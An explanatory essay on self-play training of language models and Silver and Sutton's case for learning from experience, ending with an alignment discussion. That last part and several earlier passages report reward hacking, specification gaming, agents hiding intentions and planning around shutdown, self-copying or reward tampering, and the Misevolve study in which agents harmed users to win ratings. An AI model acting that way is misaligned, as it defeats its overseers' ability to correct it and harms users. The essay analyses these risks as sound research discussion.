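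In some experiments, the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this helped. Kuba and colleagues therefore had a copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added this rating to both players' rewards. Training then stayed stable, but the game was no longer zero-sum.

After self-play, the model won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting version; an equally good model would have won about a third. Training on Alpaca, an existing collection of requests, gave almost the same result, 40.9%. Self-play after Alpaca training raised the win rate to 43.1%, but the model got worse at one type of user request. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the win rates depend on another model's judgments.

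Other systems look up the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) lists Search Self-Play as an extension of the method to finding information. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in which the setter uses a search engine to construct a question and its answer. The solver does its own search and earns a reward if its answer matches the setter's.

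Zhang and colleagues also give a third copy of the model the setter's record of how it constructed the question. This copy gives the solver feedback on every word of its response, whereas the reward depends only on whether the final answer was right. They report that this makes learning two to three times as efficient as ordinary self-play.

| System | What judges the answer | Human material added in training | Gain |
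|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters | Python | One seed program, which returns its input unchanged | Code and mathematics: 40.2% → 50.4% |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | The solver's most common answer | None | Mathematics: 49.2% → 54.7% in three rounds |
| Language Self-Play, 3 billion | A reward model | Preference data used to train the reward model | Wins against the starting model: 33% → 40.6% |
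| π-Play, 8 billion | The answer the setter found | Documents available to the search engine | Seven sets of factual questions: 21.3% → 40.0% |

The gains were measured on different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. On the same questions, an agent trained on human-made questions averaged 34.7%, and Dr. Zero, an earlier self-play agent, averaged 39.3%. Ordinary self-play therefore already had most of π-Play's advantage over training on human-made questions.

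*SPIRAL* (2025) stays closer to AlphaZero by having a language model play zero-sum games against itself to improve its reasoning. The rules determine who wins, so the system needs neither a vote nor a reward model. But the model practices only on those games, so what it learns has to carry over to other kinds of problems.

### How shared errors become training data

Voting is useful only if the solver's most common answer is usually right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how voting fails. If six of ten attempts make the same mistake and the other four are correct, training rewards the six. The next time, perhaps seven attempts make that mistake. The majority grows while its answer stays wrong, and this happens more often on hard problems.

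Setters are supposed to make problems harder, so the labels tend to get worse during training. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's voted answers declined from 79% in the first round. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about videos, computes correct answers with a program, so voted answers could be checked against them. The most common of eight answers was wrong for 57% of the questions with a smaller model and 48% with a larger one. Keeping only unanimous answers would not have solved the problem, because the smaller model gave the same wrong answer all eight times for 21% of the questions.

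More careful labelling slows the decline. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares answers that a model gives directly with answers it assembles from solutions to smaller problems. For short programs in Bash, a language for controlling a computer, 90.6% of the assembled answers were correct in the first round and 80.6% in the third. The accuracy of the direct answers fell from 7.9% to 0.5%.

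### Filtering the problems

Pu and colleagues asked whether stable training depends more on the reward or on the choice of problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Absolute Zero's deduction task, where it initially predicted 14% of outputs correctly. Some solvers earned a reward for the correct output, and others for agreeing with the other attempts at the same problem. In three of the seven main experiments, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

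With the filter, accuracy rose to 71% for solvers rewarded for correct outputs and 67% for those rewarded for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions tested. Solvers rewarded for agreement soon agreed almost perfectly on wrong answers. Solvers rewarded for correct outputs also failed, because the pool filled with programs whose outputs depended on chance or other details that the solvers could not predict.

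Small failures in the filter were hard to notice. When it admitted 5% of faulty programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems hardly changed. When it admitted 40%, test accuracy was 0.4%, but a broader average that included other kinds of coding tasks still looked normal.

Voting looks safer in Pu and colleagues' system than it is in R-Zero because Python had already filtered out problems with no correct output, although the solver didn't have the correct outputs. A system for mathematics problems written in ordinary language has no program like this to remove badly posed questions.

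Even the filtered runs stopped improving after about 440 steps. They learned quickly for about 160 steps while the setter produced new problems, then more slowly by reusing old ones. By the end, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals entered the pool, mainly because few were still suitably difficult for the solver. Admitting faulty programs did not help.

*R-Diverse* describes a less visible loss of variety, in which the questions seem different but repeat the same underlying patterns. It reports that R-Zero's early gains often shrink as training continues. One remedy, used in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), is to show the setter a small set of human-labelled examples and also train the solver on human data. This gave an 8-billion-parameter model 3.0 points more than R-Zero did.

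### A perfect checker and a poor setter

Formal mathematics removes the uncertainty about answers, because a proof checker for a language such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned with such a checker and reached Olympiad-level results, according to a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Like AlphaZero's simulator, the checker applies the rules exactly. But it does not supply theorems to prove, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. AlphaProof's problems came from human mathematics. For especially hard ones, it also trained on related problems written by a fixed version of Gemini.

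In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a setter that learns can do better. They started with 5,000 theorems translated automatically into Lean and removed those that another language model judged impossible to prove because of translation errors. Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem expresses the intended problem. This left 3,323 theorems, mostly from school and undergraduate problems, on which they ran self-play for about 200 rounds to see how many it could eventually solve.

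When the setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the setter increasingly wrote theorems of the form "A or B or C", with conclusions nearly ten times as long as those of the original problems. Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the originals. They were valid and difficult enough to earn a reward, but practising on them did little to help the solver with the original problems.

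To address this, Bailey and colleagues show the setter an unsolved theorem and have it write a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the *guide*, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the system multiplies this score by the difficulty reward. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the difficulty reward is normally 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A guide score of 0.9 gives a total reward of 0.675, while a score of 0.2 for a convoluted theorem gives 0.15.

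To compare methods, the researchers fitted a curve to each run and estimated the share of theorems it would solve with unlimited training. The estimate for the full method was 67.1%, about 7 percentage points higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. The full method also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved.

The 7-billion-parameter solver also proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, which trained on these theorems and made eight attempts at each in every round, with proofs from all rounds counted.

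Removing the guide lowered the estimate by 1.6 points, to 65.5%. This is a fairly small effect, given that Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. With both the guide and the unsolved theorems removed, self-play did no better than ordinary training, so most of the benefit came from tying the setter to problems that people had chosen.

A fixed setter, like AlphaProof's, did better than no setter. It did worse than a setter that learned, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed setter wrote. Training the solver with one common method caused the setter to stop learning. The solver's attempts became so alike that it solved most problems either every time or never, and the setter got no reward for those problems.

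### What "zero data" leaves out

Papers on these systems often say they learn from "zero data". *LongZero* (2026) explains more precisely that such methods do not need ready-made questions, because the model proposes its own tasks. Earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning needed thousands of selected problems. Zhao and colleagues expect such collections to become harder to make as models improve, and expect problems written by people to teach little to a model that has surpassed them.

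But like the ARC-AGI-3 agents, all these systems start from a language model trained on human text and code. AlphaZero could start with random weights because a random player still makes legal moves and its games still produce winners. A language model with random weights would produce text that is almost never a working program, so Absolute Zero's setter would have almost nothing to submit.

The starting model also strongly affects the result. The same training raised Llama's average score by 3.2 points and that of the slightly smaller Qwen Coder by 10.2. Qwen Coder began with lower mathematics scores than the ordinary Qwen model but overtook it after self-play, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Qwen Coder's knowledge of programming, acquired in earlier training.

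More human input enters later. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model's judgement limits what their system can achieve. π-Play's setter and solver can look up facts that people wrote down. People read the theorems generated in Bailey and colleagues' system, identified flaws and revised the guide's instructions to make it useful. None of these systems works without human data by the definition used for AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. "Zero data" refers to the absence of human-written training problems, but the system with the longest run still used such problems as targets for the setter.

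## Whether this is a route to open-ended capability gains

So far, systems that learn without human data have worked in games and simulations, while those that practise mathematics or programming were first trained on human text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks learning from scratch can go much further, and he left DeepMind to build a company around the idea. Sceptics have argued since AlphaGo's first victories that Go is unusually easy to learn this way.

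### The argument from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent in many subjects but probably not superhuman in most of them. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system, and that data doesn't contain theorems or technologies that no one has discovered yet. Human ratings also limit what a system can learn, because a system rewarded for what experts approve of cannot discover a strategy that they underrate.

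They expect experience to avoid these limits because, unlike a fixed collection of data, it changes as the learner improves. A better Go player, for example, produces better games to learn from. Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, which they say started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

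Imitation has a ceiling, but it can be somewhat above the level of the people imitated. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu, Saphra and colleagues trained a network to imitate chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When it always chose its most probable move, it played at about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so if 40% of them find the right move and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common move is the right one. Imitation can't remove a mistake that most of the players make, however. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain.

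Silver illustrates shared mistakes with a thought experiment in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. A language model released among people who believed the Earth was flat would retain that belief, he says, even if it kept improving its own code, unless it could interact with the world. The ARC-AGI-3 agents are language models that do interact with an environment. They drop a rule when an observation contradicts it, but the correction stays in their notes and doesn't change the model.

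### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major investment). Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

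The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pre-training or human data. This goes further than the 2025 essay, which predicted that agents would learn "predominantly" from experience and gave the example of AlphaProof, which learned partly from human proofs.

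Huang and Lin support the plan with AlphaGo's history, crediting the removal of human data with raising its Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But most of that gain came while DeepMind was still using human data. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives ratings of 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which still used human games, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Dropping human data therefore accounts for at most 327 of the 1,446 points.

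Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, after both had worked at Keen Technologies, another AI company (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). Their main complaint about language models is that they stop learning when they go into use. Javed says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that a company can do as much pre-training as it likes, provided the model's weights keep changing afterwards. This differs from the objection of Silver's company, which is to starting from human data.

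The obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that trains on one new example can lose much of what it had learned. Sutton's remedy gives every weight its own step size, which determines how far an error moves it. A weight with a step size of 0.001 moves a hundredth as far as one with 0.1, so most of the network can stay nearly still while a few weights adapt. The network has to learn these step sizes too. Sutton's method also steadily adds new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

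Oak Lab's larger aim is an agent that learns a model of the world, invents its own abstractions and plans with them. Sutton claims in the interview that there are "no instances" of a system that learns a model and then plans with it, although he suspects a counterexample exists, and MuZero is one. Javed narrows the claim to models built on abstractions the system has discovered for itself, such as "fly to another city" as a single step. This is more defensible, because MuZero's model predicts one button press or move at a time. Sutton's design for such an agent, called OaK, is incomplete. According to the blogger galtay's notes on his 2025 talk about OaK, Sutton rated progress on one part as "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

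The two companies also seem to disagree about simulators. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning in "a world built to teach it". Sutton and Javed think any world people build will be far too small. The real world includes friction, wear and other minds, and no agent can model all of it, if only because the other agents are just as complex. Javed adds that a human-made simulator improves only when an engineer notices what is wrong, whereas an agent that learns its own simulator can correct it whenever a prediction fails. Sutton calls synthetic data from human-designed programs "a big mistake" for the same reasons.

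DeepMind has already tried something close to a world built to teach. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), it trained agents from scratch in a 3D world that generated its own landscapes and games. After practising on 3.4 million different tasks, the final agents could play forms of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had not trained on. They learned without human data, but every task was made from ramps, coloured objects and rules that the designers had supplied.

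Neither company appears to have published results from its new approach as of early October 2026. Huang and Lin write that Silver "is proving" that such agents can develop non-human strategies for unsolved problems, but they describe no experiment. Sutton's method of adding fresh units appeared in *Nature* before Oak Lab existed, and he expects combining it with learned step sizes to take the next couple of years.

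### Testing for open-endedness

Silver told WIRED that self-taught systems can "learn and learn and learn forever, without limit". Hughes, Dennis, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2024) gave this kind of claim a precise form in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine an observer who studies what a system produces, one artefact after another, and tries to predict what will come later. The artefacts could be Go strategies, proofs or machines. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting artefact number T after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for this observer if it satisfies two conditions:

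novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnability: for every T and every t < T, there is a t′ between t and T with ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose a student studies successive versions of a Go program. After studying ten versions, she mispredicts 40% of version 20's moves and 55% of version 40's, so the later versions are more novel to her. After studying thirty, she mispredicts only 35% of version 40's moves, so she is learning. A clock doesn't provide this novelty because it never becomes harder to predict, and random dots on a television aren't learnable because watching more of them never makes the next ones easier to predict.

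The conditions, taken literally, cover unlimited time, which nobody can observe, so a practical test has to fix a period and an observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although narrow, because its play surprised experts who could then learn from it. AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training would qualify for the same reason. New strategies must eventually run out, though, because Go has a finite number of positions. The ring attack on KataGo shows that self-play can also fail to find something new and learnable for a very long time.

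Absolute Zero looks more promising in theory, because there is no limit to the programs its setter could write. But by the end of Pu and colleagues' filtered runs, almost no new problems were appearing, and the unfiltered runs filled up with unpredictable programs, the equivalent of dots on a television. The definition also doesn't require problems to be valuable, so a setter could satisfy it with an endless series of novel, learnable and pointless puzzles.

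ARC-AGI-3 agents produce new rulebooks that a person can learn from, but the novelty comes from the people who designed the games, so no new rulebooks follow once the last level ends. An agent that invented its next game would be a better candidate for open-ended gains, but it would face the same difficulty as Absolute Zero's setter.

Hughes and colleagues propose combining language models trained on fixed datasets with open-ended search, rather than starting from nothing. They argue that such a model is not open-ended by itself, since an observer could in time learn everything the dataset contains. Human text would help identify which of the endless possibilities in the search are interesting.

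### What made Go convenient

In *AlphaGo, in Context*, written in May 2017, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed seven properties of Go that made AlphaGo possible and that most real tasks lack. Later systems have managed without most of them:

| Convenient property of Go | A later system that did without it |
|---|---|
| The rules involve no chance | Stochastic MuZero, in backgammon and 2048 |
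| Both players see everything | Ataraxos, in Stratego |
| There is a list of separate possible actions | EfficientZero V2, in simulated robot control |
| A perfect simulator is available | MuZero, within its search |
| Games last only about 200 moves | Dreamer 3, in Minecraft |
| There are large collections of human games | AlphaGo Zero |
| Evaluation is clear and fast, and allows a great deal of trial and error | None of these systems |

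This is an impressive record for a list meant to show how special Go is, but each system did without only some of the conveniences. Ataraxos still had an exact simulator, and Dreamer 3 had no opponent. No system has yet done without one of the properties, and that property is also the hardest to provide in robotics, companies and laboratories.

The computer scientist John Langford made a narrower prediction in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. He pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search had long been known to work unusually well in Go, and doubted that AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to board games where the search worked less well. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi contradicted him, but his doubt has held up better in language. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1. A text can continue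 in far more ways than a chess game, and the researchers found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers. They did not get the search and the model to keep improving each other.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that these programs had not started from a blank slate, because DeepMind had built in the tree search, the rules of each game and a network layout suited to boards. He said the programs had learned the rest through reinforcement learning, and he expected more general systems to need more built-in structure, such as ways to represent objects, places and causes.

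Later work weakened some of his examples. MuZero's search needs no simulator, and Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual network design. People still designed the tree search, but Sutton would not count this against learning. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that engineers should build in only general methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, and not human knowledge about a particular subject.

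Marcus's point is stronger against Sutton's favourite comparison, which is with animals. Sutton says that squirrels learn to get into any bird feeder without going to school. This is true, but a squirrel is born with a brain, a body and drives that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A network with random weights starts without these and would have to make up for the lack with experience.

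### Trials and scores outside games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A chemistry laboratory that could run 1,000 day-long experiments in parallel would need 4,900 days, or more than 13 years, to complete as many trials. Silver and Sutton accept that physical trials take time, and say this could slow AI self-improvement because a drug trial can't be completed overnight. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended real problems that lack them.

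One reply is that a learner may need far fewer trials. EfficientZero learned an Atari game in 100,000 decisions, and in the imaginary laboratory, 100,000 experiments would take only 100 days. Another is that the learner can practise inside a learned model, as Dreamer does, so that one real trial supports many imagined ones. This works only to the extent that the model is accurate, and in chemistry, exposing errors like those that Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited would take real experiments.

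Silver and Sutton argue that the world can supply the missing score because it is full of measurable results, from exam marks to the strength of a material. Choosing among them is part of deciding what goals the system should have, which is a separate problem. For capability alone, it is enough that a measurement exists and that success on it usually means progress.

The conditions vary a good deal from one field to another:

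| Field | Cheap, repeatable trials | Reliable score | Opponent or problem source that keeps pace | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, millions | Yes, the rules name the winner | Yes, the learner's own copy, apart from shared blind spots | Yes, exact or well learned |
| Minecraft | Yes, but a single success can take 20 minutes of play | For collecting items, but not for building something good | Partly: new worlds appear automatically, but people choose the goals | For short stretches |
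| Formal proof | Yes | Yes for a proof, but not for whether the theorem is worth proving | Partly: setters drift unless human problems guide them | Yes, the checker is exact |
| Software | Mostly, if the program can run in isolation | Partly, since tests miss faults | Partly: setters run short of suitable problems | Yes for running code, but not for its users |
| Laboratory science | No | Partly: instruments measure results, but people decide what counts as a discovery | No: problems are plentiful, but nothing adjusts their difficulty | Rarely |

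Formal proof is the field most like Go, so if the approach spreads beyond games, it should go furthest in mathematics, followed by the parts of programming where tests cover most of what matters. In both fields, the condition least well met is a source of problems to train on. In laboratory science, nearly every condition would have to improve at once.

### The 2017 debate about AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older argument about how suddenly AI might improve. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether a single project could find a few powerful ideas and get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson expected progress to depend on a large stock of separate tools and knowledge, which many organisations would build together.

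In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero fitted his view far better than Hanson's. It was simpler than the original AlphaGo, used no human games, and took three days to surpass skill that humanity had needed centuries to develop. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He thought anyone who still doubted rapid gains would now have to assume that the outside world contains facts that people gathered over centuries and that an AI could not absorb quickly.

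Hanson replied in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* that computer science had long produced simple, general tools, such as sorting programs and linear regression, that outperform humans on particular tasks. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed for human-level AI, or anywhere near the last.

Nine years later, Hanson's expectation about AlphaGo Zero looks right. Its method did not turn into a general intelligence, and it ran into trouble even in seven-player Diplomacy, a game close to Go. The general systems that followed needed other ingredients, mainly a new type of network and an enormous amount of human text.

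However, the assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to future doubters now looks wrong. Language models take only months to absorb a large part of what people have written. This supports his view that a suitable design can take in centuries of knowledge quickly, although Hanson could reply that people had to accumulate the knowledge first. There is less evidence on whether one project could get far ahead of all others. In 2026, an OpenAI model took the best score on ARC-AGI-3 from an Anthropic model within six weeks, which suggests close competition so far. But Yudkowsky's prediction concerns AI that does most of its own research, and competition between today's companies may be weak evidence about that stage.

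Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, drew a different lesson from the same program in *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification* (2017). He focused on the training cycle, in which a network learns to predict the decisions of a slower search that calls the same network many times. He had proposed training other AI systems this way, with a person and many copies of the model working through a hard question in place of the search. AlphaGo Zero showed that such a cycle could produce very strong play without becoming unstable.

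Christiano's reading was about a training method, so the speed of later progress neither confirms nor refutes it. DeepSeek's failure with tree search is more relevant, since it suggests that the slow, careful step is much harder to design for language than for Go. Each Go game also ends with a definite result that corrects the cycle, while a person working through a question with no available answer gets no comparable correction.

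### Starting from human text

Most AI companies use an approach between imitation and learning from nothing. They train a language model on human text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In an unusually clean example from DeepSeek's R1 report, researchers applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), without giving it any worked solutions. Its accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Silver and Sutton cite this work as a sign that the era of experience may have begun.

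This gain could mean that the model learned new mathematics, or that it became more consistent at using what it already knew. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If a model can already solve a problem occasionally, training that raises its success rate to 80% per attempt hasn't given it a new ability, though it may look that way. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models solved more problems in total when both had many attempts. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

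In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, a model trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The limit that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore apply to short training runs rather than to the method itself. Even so, the solutions found in the longer run built on what the model had learned from human text.

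The mixed route has also produced the most general systems. For example, the leading entries on ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose quickly in 2026, were all language models. This progress counts against Silver's claim that work based on language models will not go much further. It counts less against the 2025 essay, which said that progress from imitation alone was slowing and that further progress would have to come from experience.

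These successes cannot show that human data is necessary. Outside games, nobody has trained a system without human data on comparable resources, so there is no comparison that would settle the question. In Go, the version trained with human data also came first, and AlphaGo Zero later overtook it. A company with a deadline would still train on human text, because it saves the learner a great deal of early trial and error.

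The comparison with Go fails at that early stage because random moves still produce a winner, while random text almost never produces a working program or a valid proof. A learner without human data would need a series of easier tasks, like the games in DeepMind's 3D world, that leads from its first accidental successes to useful skills. Building a series that reaches chemistry or engineering may take a great deal of human knowledge, even if none of it is used as training data.

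Some knowledge also depends on human conventions. Huang and Lin hope that a superlearner will rediscover language along with science and mathematics. It might rediscover a law of physics, which is the same for everyone. But English is a set of conventions, like the hints in Hanabi, and agents that developed their own language would have no reason to arrive at it, so they could learn it only from people or from what people have written. Silver and Sutton allow for this in a footnote, where they observe that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes people.

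## What goal such a system ends up pursuing

A learner without human data misses more than language. People who write about a football match take for granted that nobody drugs the referee, and a language model picks up such expectations from their text. AlphaZero and MuZero have no such source. They work out their strategy for themselves, and MuZero also learns a model of the rules, so the reward is the main place where their designers can express what they want. (Designers also choose the available actions and decide when an episode ends.)

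In Go, a reward of +1 for a win causes no trouble, because winning is exactly what the designers want and the program can do nothing except place stones. Elsewhere, a reward usually measures something that tends to go along with what the designer wants, and a program can sometimes earn the reward without doing what the designer wants. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes a program for the boat-racing game Coast Runners that scored points by spinning in circles while on fire, instead of following the course.

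### How better planning finds the wrong plan

Another of Byrnes's examples, here with invented numbers, shows why better planning can make this worse. A fitness assistant earns one point for every thousand steps that a user's wristband records. She walks 8,000 steps on a day when it encourages her, but only 3,000 if it spends the day ordering a paint shaker instead. Once the shaker arrives, the assistant can have the wristband strapped to the shaker, where it records 100,000 steps a day.

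| What the assistant's model predicts | Best plan for one day | Best plan for two days |
|---|---|---|
| A shaken wristband records nothing | Encourage her: 8 | Encourage her twice: 8 + 8 = 16 |
| A shaken wristband records 100,000 steps | Encourage her: 8 | Order the shaker, then use it: 3 + 100 = 103 |

With a poor model or a short search, the assistant behaves as its designer hoped, and it finds the shaker only with an accurate model and a two-day search. Unlike the tricks that Ha and Schmidhuber's controller found in Doom, this plan doesn't depend on an error in the model, so a real-world test would confirm that it works.

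MuZero would probably not find such a plan unless something similar came up in training, because its predictions are unreliable for actions it rarely takes. This unreliability offers some protection, but researchers are trying to fix it.

### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend more on measured consequences. They object to what they call human prejudgement, such as an expert rating a cake recipe before anyone has baked it. A *grounded* reward would instead depend on what happened, such as whether whoever ate the cake found it tasty.

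They accept that a single measurement would not produce an assistant that reliably does what its user wants. Their proposal is a reward that adapts to the user, computed by a neural network from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. In its simplest form, it would be a weighted sum:

reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Each m is a measurement, such as steps, hours of sleep or resting heart rate, and each w is a weight that depends on the user's goal. The agent learns to increase this reward, while a second learning process adjusts the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. If the user complained about the paint shaker, the system could put less weight on recorded steps and more on her heart rate. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of independent learning.

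Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this, because people could correct a bad reward step by step. A system told to make paperclips would detect people's concern and change course long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

### Byrnes's argument

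Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this type of agent, agrees that powerful AI will probably have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. He thinks the proposal would produce an agent that is indifferent to people and cooperates only as long as doing so serves its own goals.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways for a planning agent's goal to go wrong. In *specification gaming*, the reward is high for something the designer didn't want, as with the shaker. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward may be fine, but the learned value function the agent uses to judge plans departs from it in new situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because of learned values, even though the brain's reward system would score it highly. An addict may even take a medicine that removes the pleasure. This is good for the person, but an AI agent that edited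 its own reward in the same way would be very hard for its designers to predict. Training normally corrects the value function after a plan has gone badly, which is too late if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or change its reward.

At present, developers handle both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if necessary and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to be profitable, until an agent becomes good enough at planning to take its developers into account. Such an agent would plan around being switched off as it would any other obstacle, just as a person brings lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. It could hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

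Byrnes also does not expect agents to become kind by observing people. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also have an innate wish to fit in with others, which an artificial agent would lack unless its reward supplied it. Language models are an exception because their training turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that learns to expect the letter "a" at some point in a text will also write "a" there, so it takes on human habits without a motive. He therefore sees the friendliness of today's chatbots as no reason to expect friendliness from agents that learn mainly from experience.

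Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, an agent could raise every measurement in ways the user would hate. It could force her to exercise, drug her to make her sleep longer, or threaten her until she reported being satisfied. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". Changing how the measurements are weighted would not help if every combination had flaws like these.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has already shown a mild version of the problem with satisfaction ratings, in a simulated customer service agent that kept a record of its conversations and the ratings users gave. The agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned from this that refunds bring high ratings, and by round 60 its behaviour had become much less safe.

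The researchers also gave leading language models hand-written records of past successes and failures in 40 test cases. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated what had worked before, even when this harmed the user or the company. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the records, none of the models behaved unsafely. These ratings measured a real consequence, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but still led the agents to act harmfully. However, a company would soon notice the refunds and fix the agent. Byrnes expects this kind of trial and error to work for now.

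### Answers to Byrnes

Much therefore depends on whether errors in the reward become visible while people can still correct them. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that they must, because a system that games its reward doesn't become very capable. AlphaZero improved as much as it did because its games offered no way to cheat. An AI rewarded for its research papers might learn to write convincing papers with wrong results, and progress would stall until someone found a better way to specify the reward.

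Byrnes replied that a reward button would be enough to avoid this. For example, the owner could ask the AI to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after checking that the money is in the bank. Nobody would have to define good business in code, and the method would work until the AI could seize the button. He thinks it would fail for alignment research, where the AI would learn to produce convincing arguments, whether or not they are correct.

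This is a strong reply for results that are easy to check, but it assumes an AI that can learn from very rare rewards, which MuZero could not do in Montezuma's Revenge. Byrnes expects researchers to solve that problem on the way to human-level AI.

Byrnes's premise that reinforcement learning rewards are written in code, not natural language, is less secure. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he uses it to argue that failures developers have mostly fixed in language models will return. But SIMA 2 already learned from a language model's ratings, and such a reward can draw on what the language model has learned about human wishes. Using a language model as the judge brings human data back, and training can exploit the judge's weaknesses, as when Kuba and colleagues' model learned to answer most requests in Python. Byrnes says that a learned reward changes the form of the gaming without removing it.

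Shorter-term goals would also reduce the danger, since an assistant rewarded only for the next hour has no reason to order a shaker. Byrnes considers this too limiting for powerful AI, and long-term planning is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents. Byrnes still thinks a solution probably exists, because people can be both highly capable and kind.

Silver has been cautious about the proposal. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton is more dismissive of the danger. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. Even if this is true, it doesn't rebut an argument about how rewards work.

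### Taking control of the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may go beyond gaming a measurement and take control of the signal that delivers its reward.

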